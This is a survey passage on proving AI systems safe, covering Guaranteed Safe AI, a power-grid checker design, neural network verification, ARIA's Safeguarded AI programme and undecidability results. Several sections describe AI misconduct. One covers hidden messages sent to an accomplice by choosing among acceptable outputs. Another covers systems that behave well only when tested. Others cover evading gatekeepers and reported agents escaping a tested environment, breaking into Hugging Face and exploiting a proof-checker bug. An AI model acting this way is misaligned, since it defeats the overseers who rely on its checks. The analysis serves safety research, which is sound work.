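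The paper compares training runs that had a higher reward for two kinds of formatting with unchanged runs, at three values of β. Halving β increased the final response by a factor of only about 1.4. The response levelled off below the predicted amount, so short training alone doesn't explain the shortfall. The paper conjectures that the training process has a hidden penalty, which adds a constant β₀ to β. In a further test, that constant was 0.0029 after the reward was raised and zero after it was cut. A developer could use the corrected formula to forecast the effect of raising a reward, but it would give the wrong forecast for removing a reward for something harmful, because that is a cut.

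## Proving that a whole system is safe

Nobody can yet reliably predict which goals a large network will learn. Some researchers want to make that prediction unnecessary by letting an AI system act only when there is a proof that the result will be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues call this family of proposals Guaranteed Safe AI. The proposals have the same three parts as the thermostat proof, but a powerful AI system replaces the thermostat's one-line rule.

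### Three components and their levels

The three parts are a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier certifies that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the model. The certificate may be a proof that a bad result never happens or an upper bound on the probability that it does. The definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is probably the hardest condition to meet.

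Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Some of the levels are:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they agree with fundamental physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: rules in ordinary language that an AI system interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything people want, in every context |
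| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

Only a verifier at level 8 or above gives what they consider a strong guarantee. Level 5 for world models means using no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The tool that never presents a false inequality as proved comes close to this, since the truth of an inequality doesn't depend on the world. A system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

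### A controller for a power grid

Nora Ammann, who now directs the UK government's main programme in this area, defended the proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She thinks it suits areas with well-established science, such as electrical grids.

The British grid runs at 50 hertz and has to stay within half a hertz of that except in emergencies. Let x be the number of hertz by which the frequency is too high. In a much simplified model, a neural network chooses a correction u every second by charging or discharging batteries, which can move the frequency by at most 0.1. Changes in supply and demand add a disturbance d of at most 0.06 in either direction, so

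x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d(t).

The specification is |x| ≤ 0.5. An engineer can add a backup controller and a checker instead of proving anything about the network. The backup pushes the frequency towards 50 hertz as hard as the batteries allow, without overshooting. The checker accepts the network's output only if |x + u| ≤ 0.44, and otherwise hands control to the backup for that second.

Suppose |x| ≤ 0.5 now. If the checker accepts the network's choice, the next deviation is at most 0.44 + 0.06 = 0.5. If the backup acts, it removes a deviation of 0.1 or less, and the disturbance then leaves at most 0.06. A larger deviation shrinks by 0.1 and grows by at most 0.06, so it ends at 0.46 or less. By induction, the frequency stays within the limits forever, whatever the network does. For example, if x = 0.42 and the network proposes to add 0.05, the checker refuses, the backup acts instead, and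 a second later the deviation is at most 0.38.

Ammann calls this kind of design a "black-box simplex architecture". The checker looks only one second ahead, but the guarantee has no time limit because the backup can always recover. In this toy case the model is simple enough for experts to audit, the specification is one inequality, and people can read the whole proof, which puts the verifier at level 10.

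The proof depends on disturbances staying within the limit of 0.06 a second. In August 2019 Britain lost two large generators almost at once after a lightning strike. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the grid. A more cautious model would allow for bigger disturbances, but then safety may be impossible to prove. If disturbances can reach 0.12 a second and the batteries can correct only 0.1, the deviation can grow by 0.02 every second, and no controller can be guaranteed to keep it within the limits for more than 25 seconds. The engineer then has to buy more batteries or accept a weaker specification.

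Like Seshia and colleagues, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the system to monitor its assumptions while it runs. When an assumption fails, switching the AI system off may itself be dangerous, as in a moving car, so the monitor needs a trustworthy backup to switch to.

The network in this example could still be a bad controller. It might repeatedly let the frequency drift to the limit, so that the backup has to bring it back. Ruling that out requires a proof about the network itself, such as a proof that it lowers the frequency by at least 0.07 whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.5. Disturbances add at most 0.06, so the frequency would then fall by at least 0.01 every second until it left that range.

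A quantity that keeps falling in this way until the system reaches its target is called a Lyapunov function, and here it is the distance from 50 hertz. Nobody could write one by hand for a grid with thousands of interacting parts. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) suggests training a second network to find one and having a small, trusted program check it, since checking takes far less computation than finding.

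### Bounding what a neural network does

Verification tools prove claims about every input in a range by calculating bounds on the network's values one layer at a time. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x − y), where ReLU(z) means max(0, z) and x and y are each between 0 and 1. Then 2x − y is between −1 and 2, so the neuron's output is between 0 and 2. Doing this for every neuron gives bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in the range.

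These limits are valid but often far too wide. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. It bounds each term between 0 and 1, then subtracts the ranges as if the terms could vary separately, even though both depend on the same x.

The error can grow with every layer. Suppose each layer turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y), plus constants that keep every value positive so that the ReLUs change nothing. Two such layers produce (2x, 2y) plus constants, so the true range of each number doubles in width. Interval arithmetic doubles the width at each layer, so after two layers its range is four times the original width. After 20 layers its range is 1,024 times too wide, and a tool that relies on it will fail to prove many true statements.

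Better tools record how each neuron depends on the inputs. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, and the tool correctly computes x − x = 0. If x can be anything from −1 to 1, ReLU has a corner inside the range, and the tool encloses it between two straight lines, for example x/2 below and (x + 1)/2 above. The gap between these lines is ½ everywhere, so the tool returns the range −½ to ½, which is half as wide as the interval answer.

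Treating x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 as separate cases removes the corner and gives exactly 0 in both. But each neuron with a corner in its range can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, though good tools usually find a proof after splitting only some of them.

Research groups test such tools against each other in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. One of its long-running benchmarks uses small networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. A typical property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. Other benchmarks use image classifiers with up to a few million weights, and one has used VGG-16, which has 138 million, though some of its properties cover changes to only a few pixels. For classifiers, the usual property is that small changes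 to one particular image never change the label the network gives it. Proving this doesn't show that the label is correct, or anything about other images.

These methods can handle a controller with a handful of inputs, so someone could plausibly check the claim about lowering the frequency by 0.07. Language models are much larger, and it is also harder to write properties for them. Slightly changing a picture's pixels produces a similar picture, but changing one word of a question can reverse its meaning.

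### An assistant that gives medical advice

Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of a medical diagnosis agent. Its specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and its world model covers the human body and the environmental factors that affect disease.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take an aspirin for chest pain. Aspirin helps if the cause is a heart attack, but it can be dangerous if the cause is a tear in the aorta. Whether the advice does harm therefore depends on the state of the person's body, which the chatbot can't examine, on what they left out of the question, and on what they do after reading the answer.

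The engineer handled uncertainty about the grid by allowing every disturbance up to a limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, by allowing a whole set of possible behaviour. But a patient can misread a dose or take ten times as much. If the model allows everything a patient might do, hardly any reply can be proved harmless, and if it excludes misreadings, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

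One could replace the missing definition of harm with a trained classifier (level 4 for specifications). The proof would then show that the classifier labels every reply harmless. This brings back the Goodhart problem, because a system that searches for replies with that label can find harmful ones that the classifier has mislabeled.

The verifier would also face an enormous number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible questions of 20 tokens. The number alone doesn't rule out a proof, since the grid proof covers infinitely many values of x. But the grid proof relies on a simple formula for what happens next, and there is no such formula for what a reply does to a patient.

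Ammann concedes the point and doesn't think the method is promising for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open a domain. A narrower medical guarantee is much more realistic. For example, engineers could prove that the software controlling a drug pump never delivers more than the pharmacist's limit, whatever an AI system recommends, though the pharmacist would still have to enter the right limit.

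### "The only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make much stronger claims in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI at or beyond human level, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Three months later, in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described the goal as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics".

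Their plan starts with hardware. Powerful chips would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met safety rules. Laboratory machines that make DNA would need a similar proof before starting work, as would drones before taking off. A terrorist group trying to release a virus would meet a barrier at every stage, from designing the virus to spreading it.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect most of the certified programs not to be neural networks. A network would learn how to do a task, and other AI tools would extract the method and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They don't expect the code to perform worse, because they think networks are special only in how easily they learn. Current practice is far from this. Nobody has fully explained even the Alignment Research Center's network with 432 weights, or turned a large language model into readable code that does the same job.

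Their argument for "only" relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a powerful enough adversary may find it. This is right for a fully described finite machine, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But a machine with just one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, far too many to check. A property can be provable even though every proof is too long to write down, so failing to find a proof is only weak evidence of a flaw. The argument also concerns a mathematical description of the computer, and an adversary could attack the physical hardware in ways that description leaves out.

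### Objections and replies

The two most detailed criticisms are Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular tool for testing software and likes formal verification, but thinks its supporters promise too much.

**The model of the world.** Dickson gives the example of the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, whose engineers used formal verification only for the onboard software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. If the risks from each cause are additive, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%. Biology is far harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body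 has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a good model, someone would need to measure the starting conditions, and a map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

Ammann replies that a model can be true without being precise. For example, a model that only keeps a temperature below 50 degrees doesn't need the starting position of every molecule. The grid model similarly limits d without predicting it. This is a good answer to the demand for complete simulations, but the limit must be true and tight enough for the proof to work. Engineers have long records of disturbances to draw on when setting a limit for the grid. It is much less clear how to find a similar limit for a person's response to persuasion.

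Hatfield-Dodds objects that the method moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any safety strategy makes assumptions, and that theirs makes them explicit. Checking the model and working out what could go wrong overlap, since an engineer who asks what could exceed 0.06 is already doing both.

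**Specifying harm.** Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA-making machines to require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson notes that a sequence can do harm in several ways, for example as the genome of a new virus or when someone inserts it into a human cell. He adds that even a genuine photograph can misinform if it appears out of context.

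Ammann replies that one could instead prove something simpler that is sufficient for safety. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This requires modelling a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. She accepts that the test is beyond current capabilities and would also reject some useful gene therapies. The test also wouldn't cover Dickson's second case, in which someone puts the DNA into the cell directly.

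Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more modest machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Engineers could build it using a list of forbidden sequences, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model, with a few billion weights, far beyond what verification tools can handle. Assuming exact arithmetic to simplify the proof doesn't help, because computers round numbers and the proof can then be wrong about the program. In the usual 64-bit format, for example, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0. Ammann largely agrees but replies that the guarantee isn't about the weights, and in the grid example the checker never examines the network's internals.

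Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that hand-written or AI-written software can compete with machine learning at the tasks where learning works best. He adds that if people use verified tools to avoid building AI agents, someone will turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. Both objections are strong against replacing networks with code. They are weaker against a checker, which leaves the network in place, but a checker still requires a task with a formal specification.

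Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not much with models and specifications, at least until AI systems greatly surpassed people, which he thought would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find cases where a specification gives a surprising answer, while people audit the result. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most of the work has to be done only once, because later AI systems can reuse the same models and specifications. Since then, AI systems have made proofs much easier to produce, as both sides predicted. There is no comparable evidence yet that they make it easier to model the physical world.

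**Physical attack.** Dickson asks how anyone would know that their machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a backdoor, and a customer who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems through the hardware. In one type of hardware attack, a program reads the same row of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

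Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular machine, and accepts that people would then have to trust the hardware that does this. Tegmark and Omohundro propose surrounding that hardware with sensors for heat, pressure, radiation and movement, and erasing its secret keys when the sensors detect tampering. They would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. But these sensors can stick like the thermostat's, and someone has to write the list of attacks. Tegmark and Omohundro also mention that an attacker could set off the sensors on purpose to disable the machine.

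**Hidden messages.** An AI system might also hide a message in an answer that passes every check. If 1,024 plans all meet the specification, the system can send ten bits of information to an accomplice by choosing among them. Ammann would require a proof that only one answer is acceptable, so that the system can only give that answer or refuse. That could work for a question with one right answer, but a grid controller with a hundred acceptable settings each second could send more than six bits a second, and the designer could limit this only by allowing fewer settings.

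Part of the disagreement comes from treating the two proposals as one. Ammann doesn't promise complete safety, and she limits the method to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physics, since a system that can could do things the world model leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro set no such limit, and the critics have the better case against those two's claims. The grid controller shows that Ammann's narrower proposal can work when somebody can write down the model and the specification.

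### Proofs about what surrounds the AI

The critics object much less to proofs about ordinary software. Dickson thinks verified code will be important as AI systems come to run power plants and water treatment works. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

These proofs avoid most of the objections. "Nobody can log in without valid credentials" is a short specification for a program whose code engineers can read and change. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, or that can be switched off remotely. HACMS, an American defence research programme, put seL4 and other verified components in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann reports that they held up against sustained attack by professional testers.

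A guarantee of this kind doesn't cover what the AI system is trying to do. If a verified operating system confines an AI agent to one folder, the agent can't alter other files through the operating system, but it can still write a harmful program in that folder and persuade somebody to run it. The specification can also leave out something that safety depends on. A provably secure lock still opens for anyone who guesses its code, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000.

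Even so, this work does better on the five questions than a proof about the AI system itself. Its objects are exactly defined, people can redesign them to make a proof easier, and someone will use the result even if forecasts about AI are wrong.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million behind these ideas. Dalrymple set out the original plan in early 2024, in which teams would show that advanced AI could run things like energy systems under mathematical guarantees. These demonstrations were also meant to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which check each output as the grid's checker does.

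The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning to produce AI systems that could use those tools, and applications. The theory projects it funded are closer to pure mathematics than most work on AI safety. ARIA lists one by Nicola Gambino on profunctors, which come from category theory and generalise relations between sets. The aim is a common language for models that mix continuous physics, chance and software, so that people can combine the models and use proofs about the parts to prove things about the whole. In 2025 Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised a further £14.2 million for software to support this. Nine teams across the UK began work on applications in areas such as infrastructure and healthcare, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*.

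In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were improving faster than he expected and would soon have many of the skills the programme had planned to pay for. He thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no team. The £18 million set aside for that phase went to the tools instead.

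The programme's aims changed too. Ammann's 2026 plan says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems, although the existing projects continue. A checker protects people only from the AI systems that have to go through it, and one reason ARIA gave for dropping the round was that developers had made risky AI models openly available, which the original plan had assumed they might not do.

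The new applications call was for security software with machine-checked proofs, and for other teams to attack the results. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes work in eight-week sprints, so teams can keep raising their goals as AI improves. By December 2026, the programme was funding eight of these projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

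ARIA had fewer finished results to report. In the most detailed one it described, a team working on the supply of medicines had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains, and started working with companies to test its methods. The original goal was to have AI systems control real grids, factories or hospitals under a proved guarantee, and ARIA described no system that does this. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and the cybersecurity projects have only just begun, so it is too early to call it a failure.

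When free to choose where to prove things first, the programme's leaders moved from physical systems to software, where the gap between the model and the real system is smallest. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the programme's money for theory and tools, so the only funding left for mathematicians hoping to join was for applications.

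## What impossibility theorems rule out

ARIA's new projects depend on finding proofs that particular software is safe. The theorems Gödel and Turing proved in the 1930s rule out much less than some papers claim. These papers argue from the theorems that nobody can guarantee the safety of powerful AI. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), for example, concludes from them that powerful enough models will be unpredictable.

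### No checker works for every program

In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and halts if the answer is "loops". The algorithm would therefore give the wrong answer for that program.

Whether a program will cause harm is also undecidable in general. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever opens a certain safe. To find out whether a program M halts, write a new program that simulates M without access to the outside world and opens the safe when the simulation finishes. The new program opens the safe exactly when M halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues published a version of this argument about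 AI in 2021.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover opening a safe either, because that is something a program does while running and not part of the function it computes. Kang and Kim therefore use the direct argument, which assumes that at least one program opens the safe, and that running a sealed simulation first neither opens it nor prevents a later instruction from opening it.

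We can still prove that a particular program is safe, and the thermostat and the grid controller both have short proofs. People who accept Arrow's theorem have to give up one of its conditions, and here the obvious one to give up is that the method must work for every program. Linux does this for small programs that users add to its kernel. Its verifier admits only those it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones.

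A gatekeeper may lose very little by rejecting some safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. A gatekeeper can reject the program without settling the conjecture.

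### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and propose building AI systems only from proven parts, combined in ways that preserve the proofs. They would also require every system to halt within a limited number of steps. A neural network without loops meets this requirement because each layer takes a fixed amount of computation. If its inputs have L bits, a checker can run it on all 2^L of them and pass each output to a "judge", a function that returns true or false. Whether every output passes the judge is therefore decidable, though for inputs of realistic size the check would take too long to be practical.

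Melo and colleagues' practical alternative is to run the judge on each output and replace any it rejects with an approved default. This works like the grid's checker and also requires that somebody be able to write the judge, which they call the main difficulty.

The halting requirement also limits what a system can do. A language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent that calls the model repeatedly can still run forever, so it needs its own limit. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), the preprint of the same work, Melo, Máximo and colleagues suggest giving an agent that runs too long a penalty larger than the total reward it could ever receive, and accept that this reduces its capabilities. A judge that approves outputs one at a time could also miss harm that several approved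 steps cause in combination.

Halting doesn't make safety decidable unless the inputs are limited too. Pérez-Acle considers a program that, on input n, outputs 1 if a given machine M halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. The program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means deciding whether M halts. A system also doesn't have to halt to be proved safe. The thermostat runs forever, and its safety proof covers all of that time. Even when safety is decidable, the system may turn out to be unsafe, as the preprint acknowledges.

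### Rulebooks for programs

Pérez-Acle's theorem concerns a gatekeeper that decides which AI-written programs may run. He assumes that the programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory, that the rules apply only to visible behaviour, and that every verdict needs evidence a machine can check in finite time.

If the rule is "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens, but no set of checkable rules can confirm every safe program. If the rule is "every request eventually gets an answer", the gatekeeper can't confirm every violation or every program that complies. A program that answers today's request may not answer tomorrow's, and one that hasn't answered yet may still do so. Both limits also apply to a rule that published output must not depend on a secret.

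Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the ingredients are classical, and the part about the safe repeats Alfonseca and colleagues' argument. He adds a way to construct a safe program that a given set of sound rules will fail to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules certified the program, it would find the certificate and open the safe, which would make it unsafe. Sound rules therefore never certify it, so its search never succeeds and it is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rules.

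He also advises people who write rules to choose requirements that a finite record can confirm, such as requiring a program to publish a signed approval before acting. Once the record shows that the program did this, nothing it does later can change that. Rules that use "never" or "always eventually" can't be confirmed this way.

Hard cases seem to be rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, and about 1.6% of those he could classify were unsafe. All the unsafe ones opened the safe within 123 steps. But an AI system trying to get past a gatekeeper wouldn't choose its programs at random.

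### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers an update rule that turns each program into its successor. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. The result assumes that what the successor computes depends only on what the original computes, that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, as does its successor.

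As he says, this is Rice's theorem applied to the property of preserving safety. (His assumption about silent programs excludes ordinary prohibitions, since a silent program never opens the safe, but a small change to the proof would cover those.)

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a general system can have a lasting certificate only once it stops changing what it computes, but this doesn't follow. If the grid's neural network retrains itself every night but can't alter the checker or the backup controller, it may compute something different every day, and the same induction still proves that the frequency stays within its limits. A rule that installs a successor only with a checked proof of safety doesn't meet his assumptions either, because it never makes a safe program unsafe. He could reply that such systems aren't fully general, since they can't change themselves without restriction, but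 then his conclusion is largely a matter of definition.

He also objects to Melo and colleagues' proposal, arguing that one finite machine can be checked, but a system that changes itself needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might reach. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Mathematicians can still prove a particular statement for all sizes at once, such as that every finite queue with someone in it has a first person.

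### Tests that a system can recognise

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) asks whether tests can distinguish an aligned system from one that only behaves well when tested. The theorem assumes that testers see a finite set of interactions, that systems can react to signs of being tested, and that two possible systems behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. Both systems then produce each test result with the same probability, so no method that uses only those results can tell them apart.

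The third assumption contains nearly the whole conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not universal. The theorem resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone doesn't determine goals, and neither covers evidence from inside the system.

A more useful addition is a bound on how much behaviour can change between testing and use. Suppose the two are equally likely beforehand, and the system's observations give, on average, I bits of information about whether it is being tested. Then the probability of any action differs between testing and use by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points.

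The bound follows from standard information theory, but it gives testers a quantity, I, to reduce. Reducing it far enough would be hard, because ruling out a difference of one in a million would require I to be about 5 × 10⁻¹³.

### A theorem about the wrong property

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) claims to prove that any set of guardrails will let some harmful prompts through. The proof uses Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. For a large enough n, a given proof system can't prove any statement of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n", although infinitely many such statements are true.

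Vassilev takes x to be a forbidden prompt, but the unprovable statement is about how compressible the prompt is, not whether it is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about its compressibility. For example, a filter that rejects every prompt would be useless, but it would block all the harmful ones, so the conclusion can't be right as stated.

### The cost of checking a finite system

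Real computers have finite memory, so Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but there are still too many cases to check one at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must sometimes take about as long as running the program would. Suppose the checker has to decide whether a program opens the safe within T steps. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before T steps, its prediction is wrong. Pérez-Acle adapts this argument from a classical theorem about running times.

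*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies how hard it is to prove that a model never reveals a secret. If a prompt makes the model leak, anyone can confirm it by running that prompt. For general models without randomness, deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. Unless NP = co-NP, some models that never leak have no short certificate that a computer can check quickly.

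Besides these general results, Feng and Stiller identify designs that are easy to certify. Suppose a model leaks exactly when β + A/B is positive, where β is a constant, A and B are sums with one term for each token of the prompt, and B is always positive. This describes a simplified model with one attention head, the component that combines information from different positions. Multiplying by B gives βB + A, which has the same sign and is also a sum with one term per token. A program can therefore find the worst prompt by choosing the worst token at each position separately. For 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 10⁸ evaluations, whereas checking every prompt would take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

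With two heads, the condition involves A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂. Clearing the denominators multiplies sums together, so the worst token at one position depends on the others. This makes exact certification co-NP-complete. The same happens with two layers of one head each. Large language models have many layers and heads, so the easy method doesn't apply to them.

Without a certificate, developers have to rely on tests that may miss leaks. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models and recorded the response to every prompt in a set of 4,096. In 30 cases the model leaked its secret on at least one prompt. A test of 256 randomly chosen prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of those cases, on average. If only one prompt triggers a leak, the test misses it 94% of the time.

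Großmann uses hardness results like these to argue that alignment is "not solvable", while granting that they describe the worst case and that narrow problems may be solvable. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, but in practice the tools in VNN-COMP can do it for many small networks.

### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no prompt filter much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The result covers filters that screen prompts before they reach the model, must let ordinary prompts through, and can't use the model's internals, though their builders can query the model. The proof also assumes that some puzzles are quick to create but take a known, larger amount of computation to solve.

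The assumption about puzzles is a hardness assumption like those in cryptography. The best-known construction uses arithmetic modulo a product of two primes, as RSA does, so a fast factoring algorithm would break that construction. This would remove some of the support for the theorem, but it wouldn't show that filters work.

Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters that read the model's answers, which applies even to some filters that run for longer than the model. The result concerns cases where harm is hard to recognise. On the grid, however, harm is a violated inequality, which the checker can test for immediately.

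"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. This is broader than what the paper proves, because its theorems concern specially constructed models whose behaviour it admits may be contrived. It replies that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, including a theft of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency in 2016. A developer could reasonably conclude that a filter with much less computing power than the model shouldn't be the only safeguard on a model they don't trust. The theorem about prompts doesn't rule out a monitor with as much computing power as the model, or one that examines the model's internals.

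### "Never" and "there is a proof"

Kang and Kim compare two events of 2026 in which AI systems proposed candidates and a computer checked whether they worked. OpenAI agents escaped from an environment that the company had tested and validated, then broke into Hugging Face in July. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs.

A sentence is provable if *there is* a proof of it, so finding one proof is enough to show that it is provable. Logicians call a claim of this form a Σ₁ statement. A program is safe if, *for every* input and every number of steps, nothing forbidden happens. This claim is a Π₁ statement. One successful attack refutes it, but passing tests establishes it only if the tests cover every case.

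A better AI searcher can find more attacks, but failing to find one doesn't prove a program safe. Suppose a developer searches each program for attacks and declares it safe if the search finds none within a preset budget. Kang and Kim prove that any such procedure would declare infinitely many unsafe programs safe. If there were only finitely many, someone could list them as exceptions, and the procedure with its list would decide safety for every program, which is impossible.

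An AI system can still search for a safety proof, and a proof assistant can check the result. Some safe programs cannot be proved safe from a given set of axioms, but designers can choose ones with proofs.

Even then, the guarantee depends on the proof assistant being sound. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed several bugs in its trusted core, and an OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a contradiction in two different ways.

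The axioms also have to be consistent, and Gödel showed that they can't prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent. If they are consistent, any safety statement they prove is true. If a provable safety statement were false, some finite run of the program would violate it. The axioms can verify any finite run, so they would prove the statement's negation too, which would make them inconsistent.

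Finally, the specification has to express what people mean by "safe", and the mathematical model has to match the deployed machine. In July, the tests of OpenAI's environment modeled its package registry only as a channel for downloading software, but the agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a safety proof based on the same model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

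## Running a project when AI systems write the proofs

Until recently, a mathematician starting an alignment project could expect to spend most of the time looking for a proof. AI systems have changed that. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI gave an internal model roughly four thousand problems and released the resulting 722 papers in October 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists Fermat's Last Theorem and a result on the equations of fluid flow among the theorems that now have formal proofs.

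Definitions have not become cheap in the same way. On the funding site Manifund, a mathematician who wants to formalise AI safety theory admits that the field is shorter of good definitions and conjectures than of proofs. A project now looks roughly like this:

1. State the safety concern in one sentence.
2. Find the smallest case that still contains it.
3. Look for a counterexample.
4. Fix the definitions.
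5. Prove the theorem.
6. Formalise it.
7. Have someone else check the statement.
8. Test the hypotheses on a trained model.

AI systems can do most of the proving and formalising. They can help with the rest, but so far people have had to catch many of their mistakes.

### Levine's problems

Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, wrote his September 2026 survey for mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety. It contains eight open problems, and six of them come with a small first case:

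| Question | First case |
|---|---|
| How much proof search do two FairBots need in order to cooperate? | Take two explicit programs and a weak proof system, and tabulate the smallest limit that works |
| How many experiments reveal an agent's world model? | Two binary variables |
| How much accuracy does a network lose if its concepts must have well-separated directions? | Prove or refute that penalising the average overlap reduces the largest one |
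| Does a low learning coefficient force a network to use a method people can read? | Addition modulo 5 with nine hidden neurons |
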